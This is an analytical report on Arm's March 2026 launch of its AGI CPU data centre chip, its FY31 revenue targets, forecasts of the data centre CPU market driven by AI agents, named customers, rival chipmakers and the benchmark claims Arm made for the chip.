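# Arm's AGI CPU revenue targets and the March 2026 share price jump

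## Arm, its new chip and the March 2026 forecast

Arm Holdings is a British company, based in Cambridge, that designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's software. For more than 35 years it licensed its designs to customers, who made and sold the chips. On 24 March 2026 it launched its own data centre chip, the AGI CPU. It told investors that the chip would bring in about $15 billion a year by the fiscal year ending in March 2031. Including its older business, Arm expected about $25 billion of revenue that year, roughly five times the current level. Its shares rose about 16% the day after the launch.

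### How Arm earned its money before 2026

Arm began as a joint venture involving Acorn Computer, Apple and the chip company VLSI to make a low-power processor for hand-held computers. That first product did poorly. In *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Haas told Thompson that the breakthrough came by accident, when Texas Instruments needed a small controller for a Nokia phone and licensed Arm's. Arm technology later went into the iPhone. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), more than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 used its CPUs, and its customers have shipped more than 350 billion chips containing Arm technology.

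A company that wants to build such a chip normally pays Arm in two stages. It first pays a licence fee for access to the designs, even if it never produces a chip. Once it ships chips, it also pays a royalty on each one, usually a percentage of the chip's price. Years can pass between the licence fee and the first royalties, because the customer has to finish its chip and have it made. A good year for licences is therefore an early sign of future royalties, but not a guarantee.

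Arm (2026) reported in its shareholder letter of 6 May that royalties came to $2.61 billion and licences to $2.31 billion in FY26, the fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2026. Royalties rise and fall with sales of phones, servers and cars. Licence revenue is more uneven because Arm books the fee for an existing design when it delivers the design or when the licence term begins, whichever is later, so one large contract can lift a single quarter. When a customer subscribes to future designs, Arm spreads that part of the fee over the life of the contract. Nearly all royalty and licence revenue is gross profit, since another copy of a design costs Arm almost nothing.

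Over the past few years Arm has also sold compute subsystems (CSS), each a single tested unit made up of blocks that Arm used to license separately. Haas estimates that a CSS contains about 95% of the licensed design that goes into a chip. Customers still have to add parts such as the memory controllers and the connections to other devices, but some have told Arm that using a CSS saves them a year or more.

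On the day of the launch, Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, told investors that Arm charges about 5% of the chip's price for a CPU design and about twice that for a CSS, which is larger.

### Why a finished chip is a different business

Child explained the move into chips with a hypothetical chip that sells for $1,000. Arm collects about $50 if a customer builds the chip from Arm's CPU design, and about $100 if the customer starts from a CSS. If Arm sells the chip itself, it books $1,000 in revenue and keeps about $500 after the direct cost of making it. Arm then makes five to ten times as much profit per chip, though its margin is half as high.

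Part of the forecast rise from $5 billion to $25 billion comes from a change in what Arm counts as a sale. Chip revenue, unlike royalty revenue, includes the money Arm pays its manufacturers. If Arm's customers sold $15 billion of chips built on its designs, Arm would collect between $0.75 billion and $1.5 billion in royalties at Child's rates.

Selling its own chip also changes Arm's risks. Arm collects a royalty after another company has paid for the manufacturing and found a buyer. With its own chip, Arm has to commit money to factories and suppliers in advance, estimate how many chips customers will want, and hold the unsold ones if it guesses too high. The annual report lists these among the company's principal risks, along with manufacturing defects, low yields (too few working chips per wafer) and dependence on the supply of memory. Haas, who has spent most of his career at companies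 that sell chips, told Thompson that Arm had spent 35 years building an operation to deliver designs, and that "doing chips is a whole different deal".

Some of Arm's existing customers sell or build data centre processors with its technology. Arm acknowledges in its annual report that customers who see a conflict of interest could reduce their business with it, press for better terms or move to another architecture. It has said publicly that no customer has to switch, and that customers can choose the separate designs, the CSS or the finished chip for each project.

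Arm sells the AGI CPU as a processor only. It has published designs for complete servers, but companies such as Supermicro and Lenovo build them, and buyers source their own memory. The $15 billion is therefore meant to come from processor sales alone. Haas said Arm would probably report chip revenue separately from licences and royalties, which would make the target fairly easy to check.

### The AGI CPU

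AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs. Accelerators need CPUs to schedule the work, fetch the data and send the results on. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, Awad argues that this job is growing because of agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools along the way. An agent may search a database, run some code and call a second model before it answers, and much of that is ordinary computing that CPUs do.

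At a press session on launch day, Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's data centre business, described three uses for the chip (transcript in Arm, 2026). It can sit in the same server as a group of accelerators and feed them. It can fill a whole rack next to the accelerators, where it runs the agents and decides which model or tool to call. Or it can handle the extra traffic that agents create in the rest of the data centre, in applications and networking equipment. Only the first use ties the number of CPUs closely to the number of accelerators. The other two depend on how much work agents generate, and the forecast relies heavily on that.

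The largest version of the chip has 136 cores, each able to work on its own task, and Arm also lists versions with 128 and 64. The cores are Neoverse V3, Arm's design for data centres, and the chip builds on a CSS that Arm already licensed to others. Its standard power rating is 300 watts. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes it on a 3-nanometre process, as two identical pieces of silicon in one ordinary package. Arm has not disclosed the price, but at the investor session its executives pointed analysts to comparable x86 chips, the type that Intel and AMD sell, at just under $2,000. According to Arm's transcript, they also expected later generations to cost more.

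Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the chip's lead partner, co-developer and first customer. By Haas's account, the two companies were discussing a CSS licence in mid-2025 when Meta asked whether Arm would build the whole chip instead. Meta's engineers had plenty of other chip projects, and Meta did not mind Arm selling the result to others. That history helps to explain how Arm had a working product less than a year later. But the chip began as a request from one very large buyer, and other buyers may not share Meta's needs to the same extent.

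It is safest to treat "AGI" in the chip's name as a brand name. The letters usually stand for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, which the chip is not. A journalist at the press session asked how much to read into the name and whether it implied anything about the timing of AGI. Haas talked about AI being everywhere and CPUs being indispensable, and said that the name "felt right", but never said what the letters stood for. Arm's launch announcement and product page do not explain them either. Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon* quotes Arm's phrase "agentic AI infrastructure", but that phrase describes the chip's purpose rather than the meaning of the initials.

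### The targets for FY31

Child set out the forecast in his prepared remarks on 24 March. For FY31 he expected:

- about $15 billion of revenue from the AGI CPU business;
- about $10 billion from the IP business, which is Arm's name for licences and royalties together;
- $25 billion in total;
- more than $9 of non-GAAP earnings per share.

"Non-GAAP" means profit by the company's own measure, which leaves out costs such as staff pay in shares. In FY26 Arm earned $1.77 a share on this measure, more than twice the $0.85 it earned under standard accounting rules. The $9 figure is also non-GAAP, so it is comparable with the $1.77.

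Arm's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is numbered by the year in which it ends. FY31 therefore starts in April 2030, and nine of its twelve months fall in that year. News reports that put the $25 billion "in 2031" date the target later than Arm does.

Some reports describe a fivefold rise in revenue and others a sixfold one because they use different base years. When Child spoke, a week before FY26 closed, the last full year on record was FY25, with revenue of $4.007 billion. $25 billion is 6.2 times that figure and 5.1 times the $4.920 billion Arm has since reported for FY26. Both multiples are correct, but the one based on FY26 is better to use now.

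The summary accompanying torre.news' *Arm jumps 16% as company expects revenue windfall from new chip* (2026) wrongly attributed the sixfold rise to the chip alone. The chip target of $15 billion is less than four times Arm's FY25 revenue, and the sixfold figure is correct only for the whole company.

The table sets Child's targets against the results in Arm's shareholder letter. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on those figures.

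| | FY26 result | FY31 target | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI CPU | none | about $15bn | – | – |
| IP business | $4.92bn | about $10bn | 2.0 | 15% |
| Total revenue | $4.92bn | $25bn | 5.1 | 38% |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.77 | more than $9 | 5.1 or more | 38% or more |

The 38% is the constant annual growth rate that would take revenue from $4.92 billion to $25 billion in five years: (25 ÷ 4.92)^(1/5) is about 1.38. Arm's revenue grew 23% in FY26, its third year in a row above 20%. The older business could slow down somewhat and still reach its $10 billion, but Arm needs the AGI CPU to reach $25 billion in total, and that product had brought in no revenue when Child spoke.

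Arm also does not expect the growth to come evenly. Steady growth of 38% a year would put revenue at $6.8 billion in FY27 and $9.4 billion in FY28. But Child expected material chip revenue only from FY28, and at the launch he could point to a little over $1 billion of demand, most of it for FY28. If the IP business grows by 15% a year in the meantime, total revenue in FY28 would be around $7.5 billion, and Arm would then have to grow by nearly 50% a year for three years to reach the target. Growth below 38% in the early years therefore does not show that the plan is failing. Revenue rose 27% to $1.44 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. That is consistent with a plan that has most of its growth at the end, but also with the chips never selling well, so the early totals are weak evidence either way.

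### How firm the forecast is

Arm gives formal guidance one quarter at a time, with a range. In May 2026, for example, it forecast revenue of $1.26 billion, plus or minus $50 million, for April to June. The FY31 figures are long-term targets, given as round numbers without a range, and they don't commit Arm to any particular result for the coming year. On 24 March, Child presented them separately, after reaffirming the guidance for the quarter then ending.

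The revenue targets also fall under the usual legal warnings about forward-looking statements. Awad's launch announcement includes a warning that actual results could "differ materially" from current expectations. Most American-listed companies print much the same words, so readers can learn little from them about this forecast in particular. In its annual report, Arm acknowledges more specifically that it may misjudge demand for the chip and that customers may change their orders.

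The executives sounded much surer in front of investors. Haas called the numbers "very conservative" and said they already allowed for supply shortages. He also said Arm had beaten every projection it showed investors before its stock market listing in September 2023. As an example, Child said Arm had told investors at the listing to expect licence revenue to grow by low single digits, but it had lately been growing by more than 20% a year.

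That record is some reason to trust the $10 billion part of the forecast, where Arm has decades of experience and many of the royalty rates are already in signed contracts. It is much weaker evidence for the $15 billion, because Arm had never sold a data centre chip before and its large underestimate of licence income showed caution more than precision. In its May letter, Arm said it was "on track" for the $15 billion, but it had no chip sales to report and based the claim on a rise in what customers said they wanted to buy.

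## How large the market for data centre processors would have to be

Arm is targeting $15 billion in revenue from the AGI CPU in FY31, but it estimates that data centre CPU sales totalled only about $24 billion a year when the chip launched. In a market of that size, Arm would need a share of more than 60% to meet its target. The target is only realistic if the market grows several times over in five years. Many forecasters now expect it to, but their figures have changed so fast that no single forecast deserves much trust.

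### Arm's calculation

Child first estimated the most Arm could earn from this market without making chips. If every data centre CPU sold in a year used a CSS and Arm received a 10% royalty, it would collect $2.4 billion. This estimate is generous, because Child said the only customers for Arm's designs in this market are large hyperscalers that want to build their own chips.

A 10% royalty worth $2.4 billion implies chip sales of $24 billion, which is what Arm would book if it sold all of those chips itself. Its revenue would be higher, but the market would be the same size. Child also said finished chips would open up new customers, such as telecoms companies and smaller cloud providers. That makes it easier for Arm to win a share of the market, but doesn't increase the $24 billion, which already includes sales to every buyer.

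The last step, to more than $100 billion in FY31, is forecast growth in the market itself, at about 33% a year. Child expected customers to buy more chips and to pay more for each one, but did not say how much each would contribute. He said Arm could see its customers' plans, which outsiders cannot check. He also said Arm would not sell chips to the whole market, because some customers will keep licensing its designs and paying royalties instead.

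### Do AI agents need more CPUs?

The tools that agents use run mostly on CPUs, while the language model runs on accelerators. Arm says data centres will need more than four times their current CPU capacity as agents spread.

Arm's rivals Intel and AMD also expect AI data centres to need more CPUs. In April 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that customers used to install one CPU for every eight GPUs, but that the ratio was now one to four and heading towards parity, according to TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU*. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) predicts new racks of CPU servers alongside the GPU racks. But all three companies sell CPUs, so their agreement is weak evidence.

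Sales are better evidence, and CPUs were already scarce before Arm made its forecast. Burke (2026), in *Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?*, blamed the shortage in February on agents and on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The research firm SemiAnalysis also named reinforcement learning, together with AI coding, and noted an unexpected rise in Intel's data centre demand in late 2025. AMD's CPU revenue grew by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and the company expected growth of more than 70% in the second, according to Stocktwits' *AMD CFO Says Agentic AI Is Driving 'Tremendous' CPU Demand*. Higher prices probably account for some of the market's growth, because Intel and AMD have been charging more during the shortage, according to TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance*.

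Several research groups have measured how heavily agents use the CPU, with mixed results. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five agent programs on two servers, one with a much faster GPU. When the agent had to search a large document collection, the search ran on the CPU and took more than 80% of the total time. In a coding agent, running the code took 25% to 38% of the time on the server with the slower GPU, and up to 65% on the other. A faster GPU finishes the model's part sooner, so the CPU's part takes up a larger share of the total time. That is a reason to expect CPU demand to rise if accelerators keep improving. However, the team tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters. Much larger models usually take longer to answer, which would reduce the CPU's share. Two of the five authors work for Intel.

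Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, tested ten applications, most of them with larger models. In five of the ten, tools and other components took at least as much time as the language model. Not all of that was CPU time. A machine-learning research agent, for example, spent 90% of its time running experiments in containers with GPUs.

Time spent outside the language model can also overstate the support for Arm's case, because the processor may be mostly idle during it. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents second by second over 144 software tasks. Work outside the model took 55% to 60% of the time, but much of that went on starting up the agent's workspace, and the average CPU load was just 13.2% of a single core with one model and 7.6% with another. The paper calculates that a machine with 24 cores and 128 gigabytes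 of memory would run out of memory at 32 to 64 agents, with its CPU less than 36% busy. An operator running agents like these would need more memory well before it needed more processors.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports an even smaller role for the CPU, with running code taking between 1.9% and 3.5% of the total time across the four models it covers. Morgan Stanley told clients that the CPU side can account for 50% to 90% of an agent's running time, and took this as a sign of much higher demand, according to The Tribune. The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest this inference is risky, because a task can spend most of its time outside the model and still leave the CPU nearly idle.

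The type of work explains much of the disagreement. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on the same type of server. Average CPU use was 86% for agents that searched a local document store, 22% for coding agents and 14% for web search agents, which mostly wait for other companies' websites. Going from two cores to eight made the document agent 13 times faster and the coding agent 1.9 times faster, but sped up web search by only 4%. With a language model three times slower, the coding agent gained only 9% from the extra cores. Demand for CPUs therefore depends on which agents become common and how quickly the models respond. Better software can also replace some hardware. Limiting the number of document searches running at once to the number of cores cut the average response time by a factor of 3.2.

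Still, it can make sense to buy CPUs that are idle most of the time, because accelerators cost so much more. Bajarin (2026), in *Secret Agent CPU*, estimates from a model that GPUs sit idle while CPUs work for about 12% to 22% of the time spent on AI requests. CPUs made up about 7% of spending on data centre systems in 2024 and 2025, according to Bank of America figures in Webull's *Everyone Is Chasing Nvidia*. At that share, doubling the CPUs would add about 7% to the cost of the system and would pay for itself if it raised output by more than 7%. It might well do so for document search, but it would do little for an agent waiting on a website, and an operator can often give an idle GPU another user's request while it waits.

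It is also unclear whether buyers will want more cores or faster ones. On Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (July 2026), Haas said that more cores are better for agents because each job can have a core to itself. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found in eight experiments that core frequency, the speed at which each core runs, had the largest effect on how quickly agents finished.

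Sales and measurements both suggest that agents are adding to CPU demand. They do not support a figure as specific as Arm's "more than four times", but the market forecasts depend on that figure less than Arm's presentation implies.

### How the forecasts changed during 2026

Haas recalled on the July call that before March most people expected a future market of around $50 billion to $60 billion. AMD, for example, had forecast $60 billion for 2030 in November 2025. Arm's figure of $100 billion surprised some analysts and led to much argument over how to justify it, but within four months it was one of the lower estimates.

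AMD doubled its market forecast to $120 billion in May. Morningstar, an investment research firm, then raised its valuation of Intel and said that the growth AMD and others expected was well above its own projection from a couple of weeks earlier. In July, AMD (2026) raised its forecast again, to about $220 billion. Bank of America raised its forecast from $125 billion to more than $170 billion in June, after its analysts talked to industry executives at a conference, according to Invezz's *Nvidia, AMD, Arm stocks rally as BofA sees $170B agentic AI opportunity* (2026). By August, the bank's forecast was $210.6 billion. The banks and research firms are partly reacting to what the chip companies tell them, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

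AMD's $220 billion is the highest of the central estimates, and AMD benefits if investors believe it. But Morgan Stanley (2026), which does not sell chips, published a higher figure in a May note: $283 billion in its bull case, a deliberately optimistic scenario.

The table lists the estimates by date, with the share of each market that $15 billion would represent.

| Published | Forecaster | Estimate | Year | What it covers | Share needed for $15bn |
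|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AMD, via Stocktwits | $60bn | 2030 | CPUs | 25% |
| Before March 2026 | Common view, as Haas recalled it (Arm) | $50–60bn | Around 2030 | Data centre CPUs | 25–30% |
| March 2026 | Arm (Child) | More than $100bn | FY31 | Data centre CPUs | Up to 15% |
| April 2026 | Morgan Stanley, via The Tribune | More than $100bn | 2030 | Server CPUs, including $32.5–60bn from agents | Up to 15% |
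| May 2026 | AMD, via Morningstar | $120bn | 2030 | Server CPUs | 12.5% |
| May 2026 | Morgan Stanley, bull case | $283bn | 2030 | Server CPUs | 5% |
| June 2026 | Bank of America, via Invezz | More than $170bn | 2030 | Server CPUs | Up to 9% |
| July 2026 | AMD | About $220bn | 2030 | Data centre CPUs: general purpose, AI host and agentic | 7% |
| August 2026 | Bank of America, via Webull | $210.6bn | 2030 | Server CPUs | 7% |

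The rows are not perfectly comparable. Reuters' *Morgan Stanley sees agentic AI widening chip spending beyond graphics processors* (2026) describes the $32.5 billion to $60 billion as an addition to a market already above $100 billion, while The Tribune includes it in that total. FY31 also ends three months after calendar 2030, and a market growing by a third each year would grow about 7% in that time. Neither difference matters much compared with the gap between $60 billion and $220 billion.

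Forecasters disagree on how large the market is now. AMD's forecast starts from about $26 billion in 2025. The growth rate Bank of America forecast in June implies about $35 billion for the same year, and its August forecast implies about $60 billion for 2026. If the August figure is roughly right, the market has already reached the size most people had expected around 2030, and the old forecast of $50 billion to $60 billion looks too low. However, a shortage can raise one year's sales without changing the long-run trend.

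AMD divides the market into CPUs for general-purpose servers, "AI host" CPUs that feed accelerators, and CPUs for agents. Haas said the AGI CPU would sell into all three. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* reports that the agent segment is the smallest today, but that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects it to become the largest within three to five years. Much of AMD's forecast therefore concerns a type of demand with very little sales history.

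### How much depends on AI spending as a whole

In its slides, AMD also forecasts that sales of AI accelerators would rise sevenfold, from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030, while CPU sales would grow about 8.5 times. CPU spending would rise from 13 cents to 16 cents for every dollar spent on accelerators. Most of the growth in AMD's CPU forecast therefore comes from a much larger AI build-out, and only a little from a greater need for CPUs within it.

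Child put the market for all cloud AI chips, including networking and accelerators, at $330 billion now and about $1.2 trillion in FY31. On Arm's figures, CPUs would go from about 7% of that market to a little over 8%. Bank of America expects a somewhat bigger increase in their share, from about 7% of spending on data centre systems to about 10%.

The laboratory evidence on agents is therefore less decisive than it first appears. Even if agents need only slightly more CPU capacity than today's AI services, the market could still pass $100 billion, provided that companies keep building AI data centres at the expected pace. If accelerator sales reached only half of AMD's forecast and CPU spending stayed at 16 cents per dollar, the CPU market would be about $110 billion, still enough for Arm's original estimate. But if AI spending stalled near its 2025 level, even a doubling of CPUs per accelerator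 would leave the market far short of $100 billion.

### The share Arm would need

Arm's $15 billion target would be up to 15% of the market on Arm's own estimate, about 7% on AMD's July figure, and at least 25% on the figures common before March. A new supplier would find 7% far easier to reach than 25%, so the higher forecasts make the target look more plausible. If Arm took 15% of a $220 billion market, its revenue from the chip would be $33 billion. When an analyst asked about the later years on the July call, Child said revenue "certainly could be" much higher if the market passed $200 billion. But Arm left the target unchanged, and Child pointed to tight supply over the next couple of years.

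The table probably understates the difficulty, because part of the market is closed to outside suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use their own Arm-based processors, and none of the forecasters clearly separates this spending from the rest. If, for illustration, a third of the market went to such in-house chips, Arm would need 22.5% of the remainder in a $100 billion market, or about 10% in a $220 billion market.

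### How many chips that means

The chip has no published price, so any estimate of unit sales depends on an assumed one. At roughly $2,000, the x86 price that Arm's executives used as a comparison, revenue of $15 billion a year would require sales of 7.5 million chips a year. That falls to 3 million chips at $5,000 and 1.5 million at $10,000.

Child's remarks offer some support for the middle figure. He said the number of Arm cores in each data centre chip is rising by about 20% a year, which would multiply it by 2.5 over five years. If the price per core stayed the same, a $2,000 chip would become a $5,000 one with about 340 cores. To reach $10,000, Arm would also have to double the price of each core.

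Child did not say how many chips are sold in today's market. At an average price of $1,000 to $2,000, which is also an assumption, his $24 billion figure corresponds to roughly 12 to 24 million server CPUs a year.

| Assumed price | Chips needed for $15bn | Compared with 12–24 million a year today |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 7.5 million | 31–63% |
| $5,000 | 3 million | 13–25% |
| $10,000 | 1.5 million | 6–13% |

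Counting cores avoids some of this guesswork. At $2,000 for a 136-core chip, each core costs about $15, so Arm would have to sell roughly a billion cores to bring in $15 billion. Arm said in July that 500 million of its Neoverse data centre cores had shipped in the previous nine months, or about 670 million a year across all its customers. At today's price per core, Arm would have to sell about one and a half times that annual number in FY31 through its own chip alone. Shipments are growing fast (the first billion Neoverse cores took six years), and a higher price per core would reduce the number Arm needs to sell. But current CPU prices partly reflect the shortage, and they could fall once manufacturers add capacity.

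## Who would buy the chip and who competes for the same orders

Arm had named twelve customers for the AGI CPU by early December 2026. In November it said that several customers had placed purchase orders reaching into 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026), but it did not say which ones. The first commercial deliveries are due between January and March 2027. Until then, outsiders have to judge demand mostly from public statements, some much firmer than others.

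### What the named customers have committed to

Meta has committed the most. Arm (2026) said in its launch press release that the two companies would work together on several generations of the chip, and that eight other launch partners "will deploy" it. Most of the eight were more cautious in the statements that Awad published the same day, though OpenAI wrote that the chip "will play an important role in our infrastructure". The head of Cerebras, which makes AI accelerators, called it "a positive step for the ecosystem" and mentioned no purchase. SAP, the business software company, wrote mainly about its experience with Amazon's Graviton processors.

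Oracle's plans for the chip have become firmer. When its cloud business joined the list in June, Awad's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem* quoted an Oracle executive who was only "excited to explore" the chip. By November, Oracle planned to rent out servers with the chip in 2027, according to 金融界's *Arm赚翻了，却要“砸”客户的饭碗* (2026). However, a cloud company can start such a service with a small number of chips.

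In June, Haas also named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a customer. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm’s in-house AGI CPU* reported that the chip was already shipping to ByteDance, Oracle and Meta, which is hard to reconcile with Arm's timetable. Haas told investors in July that several customers had received "initial product", so any early shipments were probably units for testing.

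| Customer | Planned use | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Agents and general servers | Co-developer, committed to several generations |
| OpenAI | Feeding accelerators and coordinating AI work | Says the chip will be important to its infrastructure |
| Oracle | Cloud servers for rent | Plans to offer them in 2027 |
| ByteDance | Not disclosed | Named by Haas; also develops its own CPUs |
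| Cloudflare (internet services) | Agents and general servers | Praises the chip, mentions no purchase |
| Cerebras, Positron (accelerators) | Feeding their accelerators | Praise the chip, mention no purchase |
| Rebellions (accelerators) | Servers with its own accelerators | Has shown a server design |
| SK Telecom | AI data centres, with Rebellions accelerators | Includes the chip in its plans |
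| SAP | Business software | Sees an opportunity, mentions no purchase |
| F5 (networking), Verda (cloud) | Not disclosed | Named by Arm |

The uses given for Meta, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Cerebras follow Haas's grouping on Arm's July earnings call. The accelerator start-ups will need CPUs only in proportion to the accelerators they sell. Arm (2026) reported in October that Rebellions had presented a server combining the AGI CPU with its own accelerators. FuriosaAI, another accelerator company, demonstrated a similar combination.

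Arm would need very large buyers to bring in $15 billion a year from the chip. Supermicro has designed a liquid-cooled, 200-kilowatt rack that holds 336 of the chips. At roughly $2,000 a chip, Arm would earn about $670,000 from a full rack and would have to fill more than 22,000 racks a year, which would need about 4.5 gigawatts of power. At $5,000 a chip, the figures fall to about 9,000 racks and 1.8 gigawatts. Few companies build data centres on that scale. Of Arm's named customers, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and ByteDance are the most likely to do so.

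All four companies have alternatives to Arm's chip. Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* reports that Meta has agreed to invest in new CPUs from AMD and Nvidia. OpenAI is deploying Nvidia's Vera processor, and ByteDance is developing its own CPUs on both Arm and RISC-V, a rival architecture that anyone can use without paying for a licence. CRN's *Oracle Keeps Growing Cloud Footprint With Ampere After Stake Sale* reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described his company's policy as "chip neutrality". Large buyers often keep several suppliers to bargain on price and avoid shortages. This helped Arm become a supplier to these companies, but it also limits how much of their spending Arm can expect to win.

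### The operators that design their own processors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the world's largest buyers of server hardware, and each designs its own Arm-based CPU. According to an Amazon engineer quoted in Arm's press release, Amazon's Graviton chips provided most of the computing capacity its cloud business added in 2025. Google has started using its Axion processor instead of x86 chips to feed data to its latest in-house accelerators, called TPUs.

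Microsoft's Cobalt 200 shows why these companies have little need for the AGI CPU. It uses Arm's CSS V3 (Nori, 2026, *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud*). The AGI CPU also has V3 cores and started from a CSS, so Microsoft gets much of the same technology for a royalty of perhaps a tenth of the chip's price, and it can adapt the rest of the chip to its own data centres.

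Arm often cites its growth at these companies as a sign of momentum. 凤凰网 reports that Arm's share of servers at the top hyperscalers rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and that Arm expects more than 60% by the end of 2026. That growth comes from Graviton, Axion, Cobalt and Nvidia's processors. It earns Arm royalties and shows that large operators can run their software on Arm, but it is a poor guide to AGI CPU sales, because Arm cannot sell Amazon an AGI CPU for a server that Amazon fills with Graviton.

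Most of the server CPU orders that Arm could win still go to Intel and AMD. The two companies had nearly 90% of the market in 2025, while Arm-based chips had just over 10%, according to TrendForce figures cited by 彦秋 (2026), in *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手*. The Next Web's conclusion that x86 has "lost the hyperscaler-CPU war" therefore goes too far as a description of the whole market.

### CPUs that come with an accelerator

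Nvidia designs its own Arm-based CPU, Vera, and sells it to other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Nvidia also makes the accelerators that these companies want most, so it can design the CPU and accelerator together and sell them as one system.

On Arm's July call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that Nvidia, Amazon and Google all have their own accelerators, often designed together with their CPUs. He asked whether this restricted Arm, which offers only a CPU, and whether Arm planned to add other products.

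Haas replied with two examples. Google had replaced x86 with Axion in its TPU systems, which he said showed there was room for Arm alongside custom accelerators. He also mentioned NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia programme that opens its high-speed chip connections to other companies. A customer could use it to connect Vera to a custom accelerator, or connect another company's Arm-based CPU to Nvidia's Rubin accelerator. Haas said Arm had nothing to announce about NVLink Fusion for the AGI CPU.

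Neither example counters Arya's point well. Google chose a CPU it had designed itself, which supports the point and benefits Arm's IP business rather than its chip business. NVLink Fusion would make Arm dependent on a competitor's technology, and there is no product yet.

Arya's objection is weaker for some of Arm's own customers. Meta designs accelerators and plans to use the AGI CPU alongside them, while Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions make accelerators and need CPUs to go with them. The objection also applies mainly to CPUs that sit in the same server as accelerators. A rack of CPUs that runs agents' tools can work over an ordinary network, so its owner has less reason to buy both kinds of chip from one company. Arm's prospects are therefore better if most of the new demand comes from separate CPU racks.

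### AMD, Intel and Qualcomm

For buyers that don't design their own chips, the usual alternative is an x86 processor from AMD or Intel. Decades of business software already run on x86, and both companies have long relationships with server makers. Arm is competing mainly on power consumption. AMD's EPYC 9755 has 128 cores, slightly fewer than the largest AGI CPU, but is rated at 500 watts, compared with 300 for Arm's chip. xpu.pub notes that five of Arm's chips fit in the same power budget as three of AMD's.

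But the EPYC 9755 won't be the main competition for long. AMD's next-generation EPYC 9006 series has up to 256 cores and uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, one step ahead of the AGI CPU's 3-nanometre process, according to AMD's *Agentic AI*. Intel's Clearwater Forest has up to 288 cores of a smaller type. Core counts are a poor guide to speed, because cores differ in how much work each can do. But Arm presents its chip as a dense, efficient way to run many agents at once, and its competitors are aiming newer products at the same need.

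Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, has also announced an Arm-based data centre CPU, the Dragonfly C1000. Haas cited it in July as one sign that the industry was moving to Arm. The chip is good for Arm's licensing business, but it competes with Arm's own chip for customers that want an Arm processor and don't design their own.

### Is the AGI CPU twice as fast per rack?

Arm claimed at the launch that a rack of AGI CPUs delivers more than twice the performance of a rack of the latest x86 processors, which Awad based on Arm's internal estimates. From this, Arm argued that operators could save up to $10 billion in capital spending per gigawatt of data centre capacity. TechSpot responded that such claims need a lot of outside checking, and noted that the research firm Signal65 was already looking into this one.

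In October Arm published a method for testing CPUs on agent work, developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Signal65 published a comparison of the AGI CPU and AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven workloads. Uko (2026) reports in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* that the AGI CPU led by an average of 20% per chip and nearly 100% per rack.

Signal65 ran no hardware tests of its own for these benchmarks, which Arm calls independent, according to HardverFokusz's *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (2026), and the rack figure comes from a model. Signal65's *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026) describes hands-on tests of AMD's processors from earlier in the year, so the AGI CPU report is weaker evidence than the firm's name might suggest. Meta and OpenAI know what agents need from a processor, but both are also customers for the chip.

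HardverFokusz gives results for four of the seven workloads, and they vary widely.

| Workload | AGI CPU compared with EPYC 9755, per chip |
|---|---|
| fastText (sorting text into categories) | 97% faster |
| SWE-bench (coding agent) | 13% faster |
| Milvus (database for AI search) | 5% slower |
| MySQL (ordinary database) | 12% slower |
| Average of all seven | about 20% faster |

One workload, fastText, accounts for much of the average lead. Across the other six workloads, the lead would average roughly 7% to 10%, depending on how Arm calculated the mean. A company that mainly runs databases might see no gain per chip.

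Most of the advantage per rack comes from power consumption. The model uses a 24-kilowatt rack, which can power 21 to 23 Arm servers but only 13 AMD servers at 1,700 watts each. Multiplying Arm's 1.6 to 1.8 times as many servers by its 20% lead per chip gives 1.9 to 2.1 times the performance per rack, which matches the reported average of 1.99. Even on MySQL, where AMD's chip is faster, an Arm rack would deliver about 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance of an AMD rack.

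This comparison is reasonable because power is a limit in many data centres, but an operator with power to spare would see something closer to the 20%. The Arm rack also needs 60% to 80% more servers, each with its own memory, which is currently scarce and expensive. Performance per dollar may matter more to many buyers than performance per rack, but nobody can work it out without a price for the chip or the servers.

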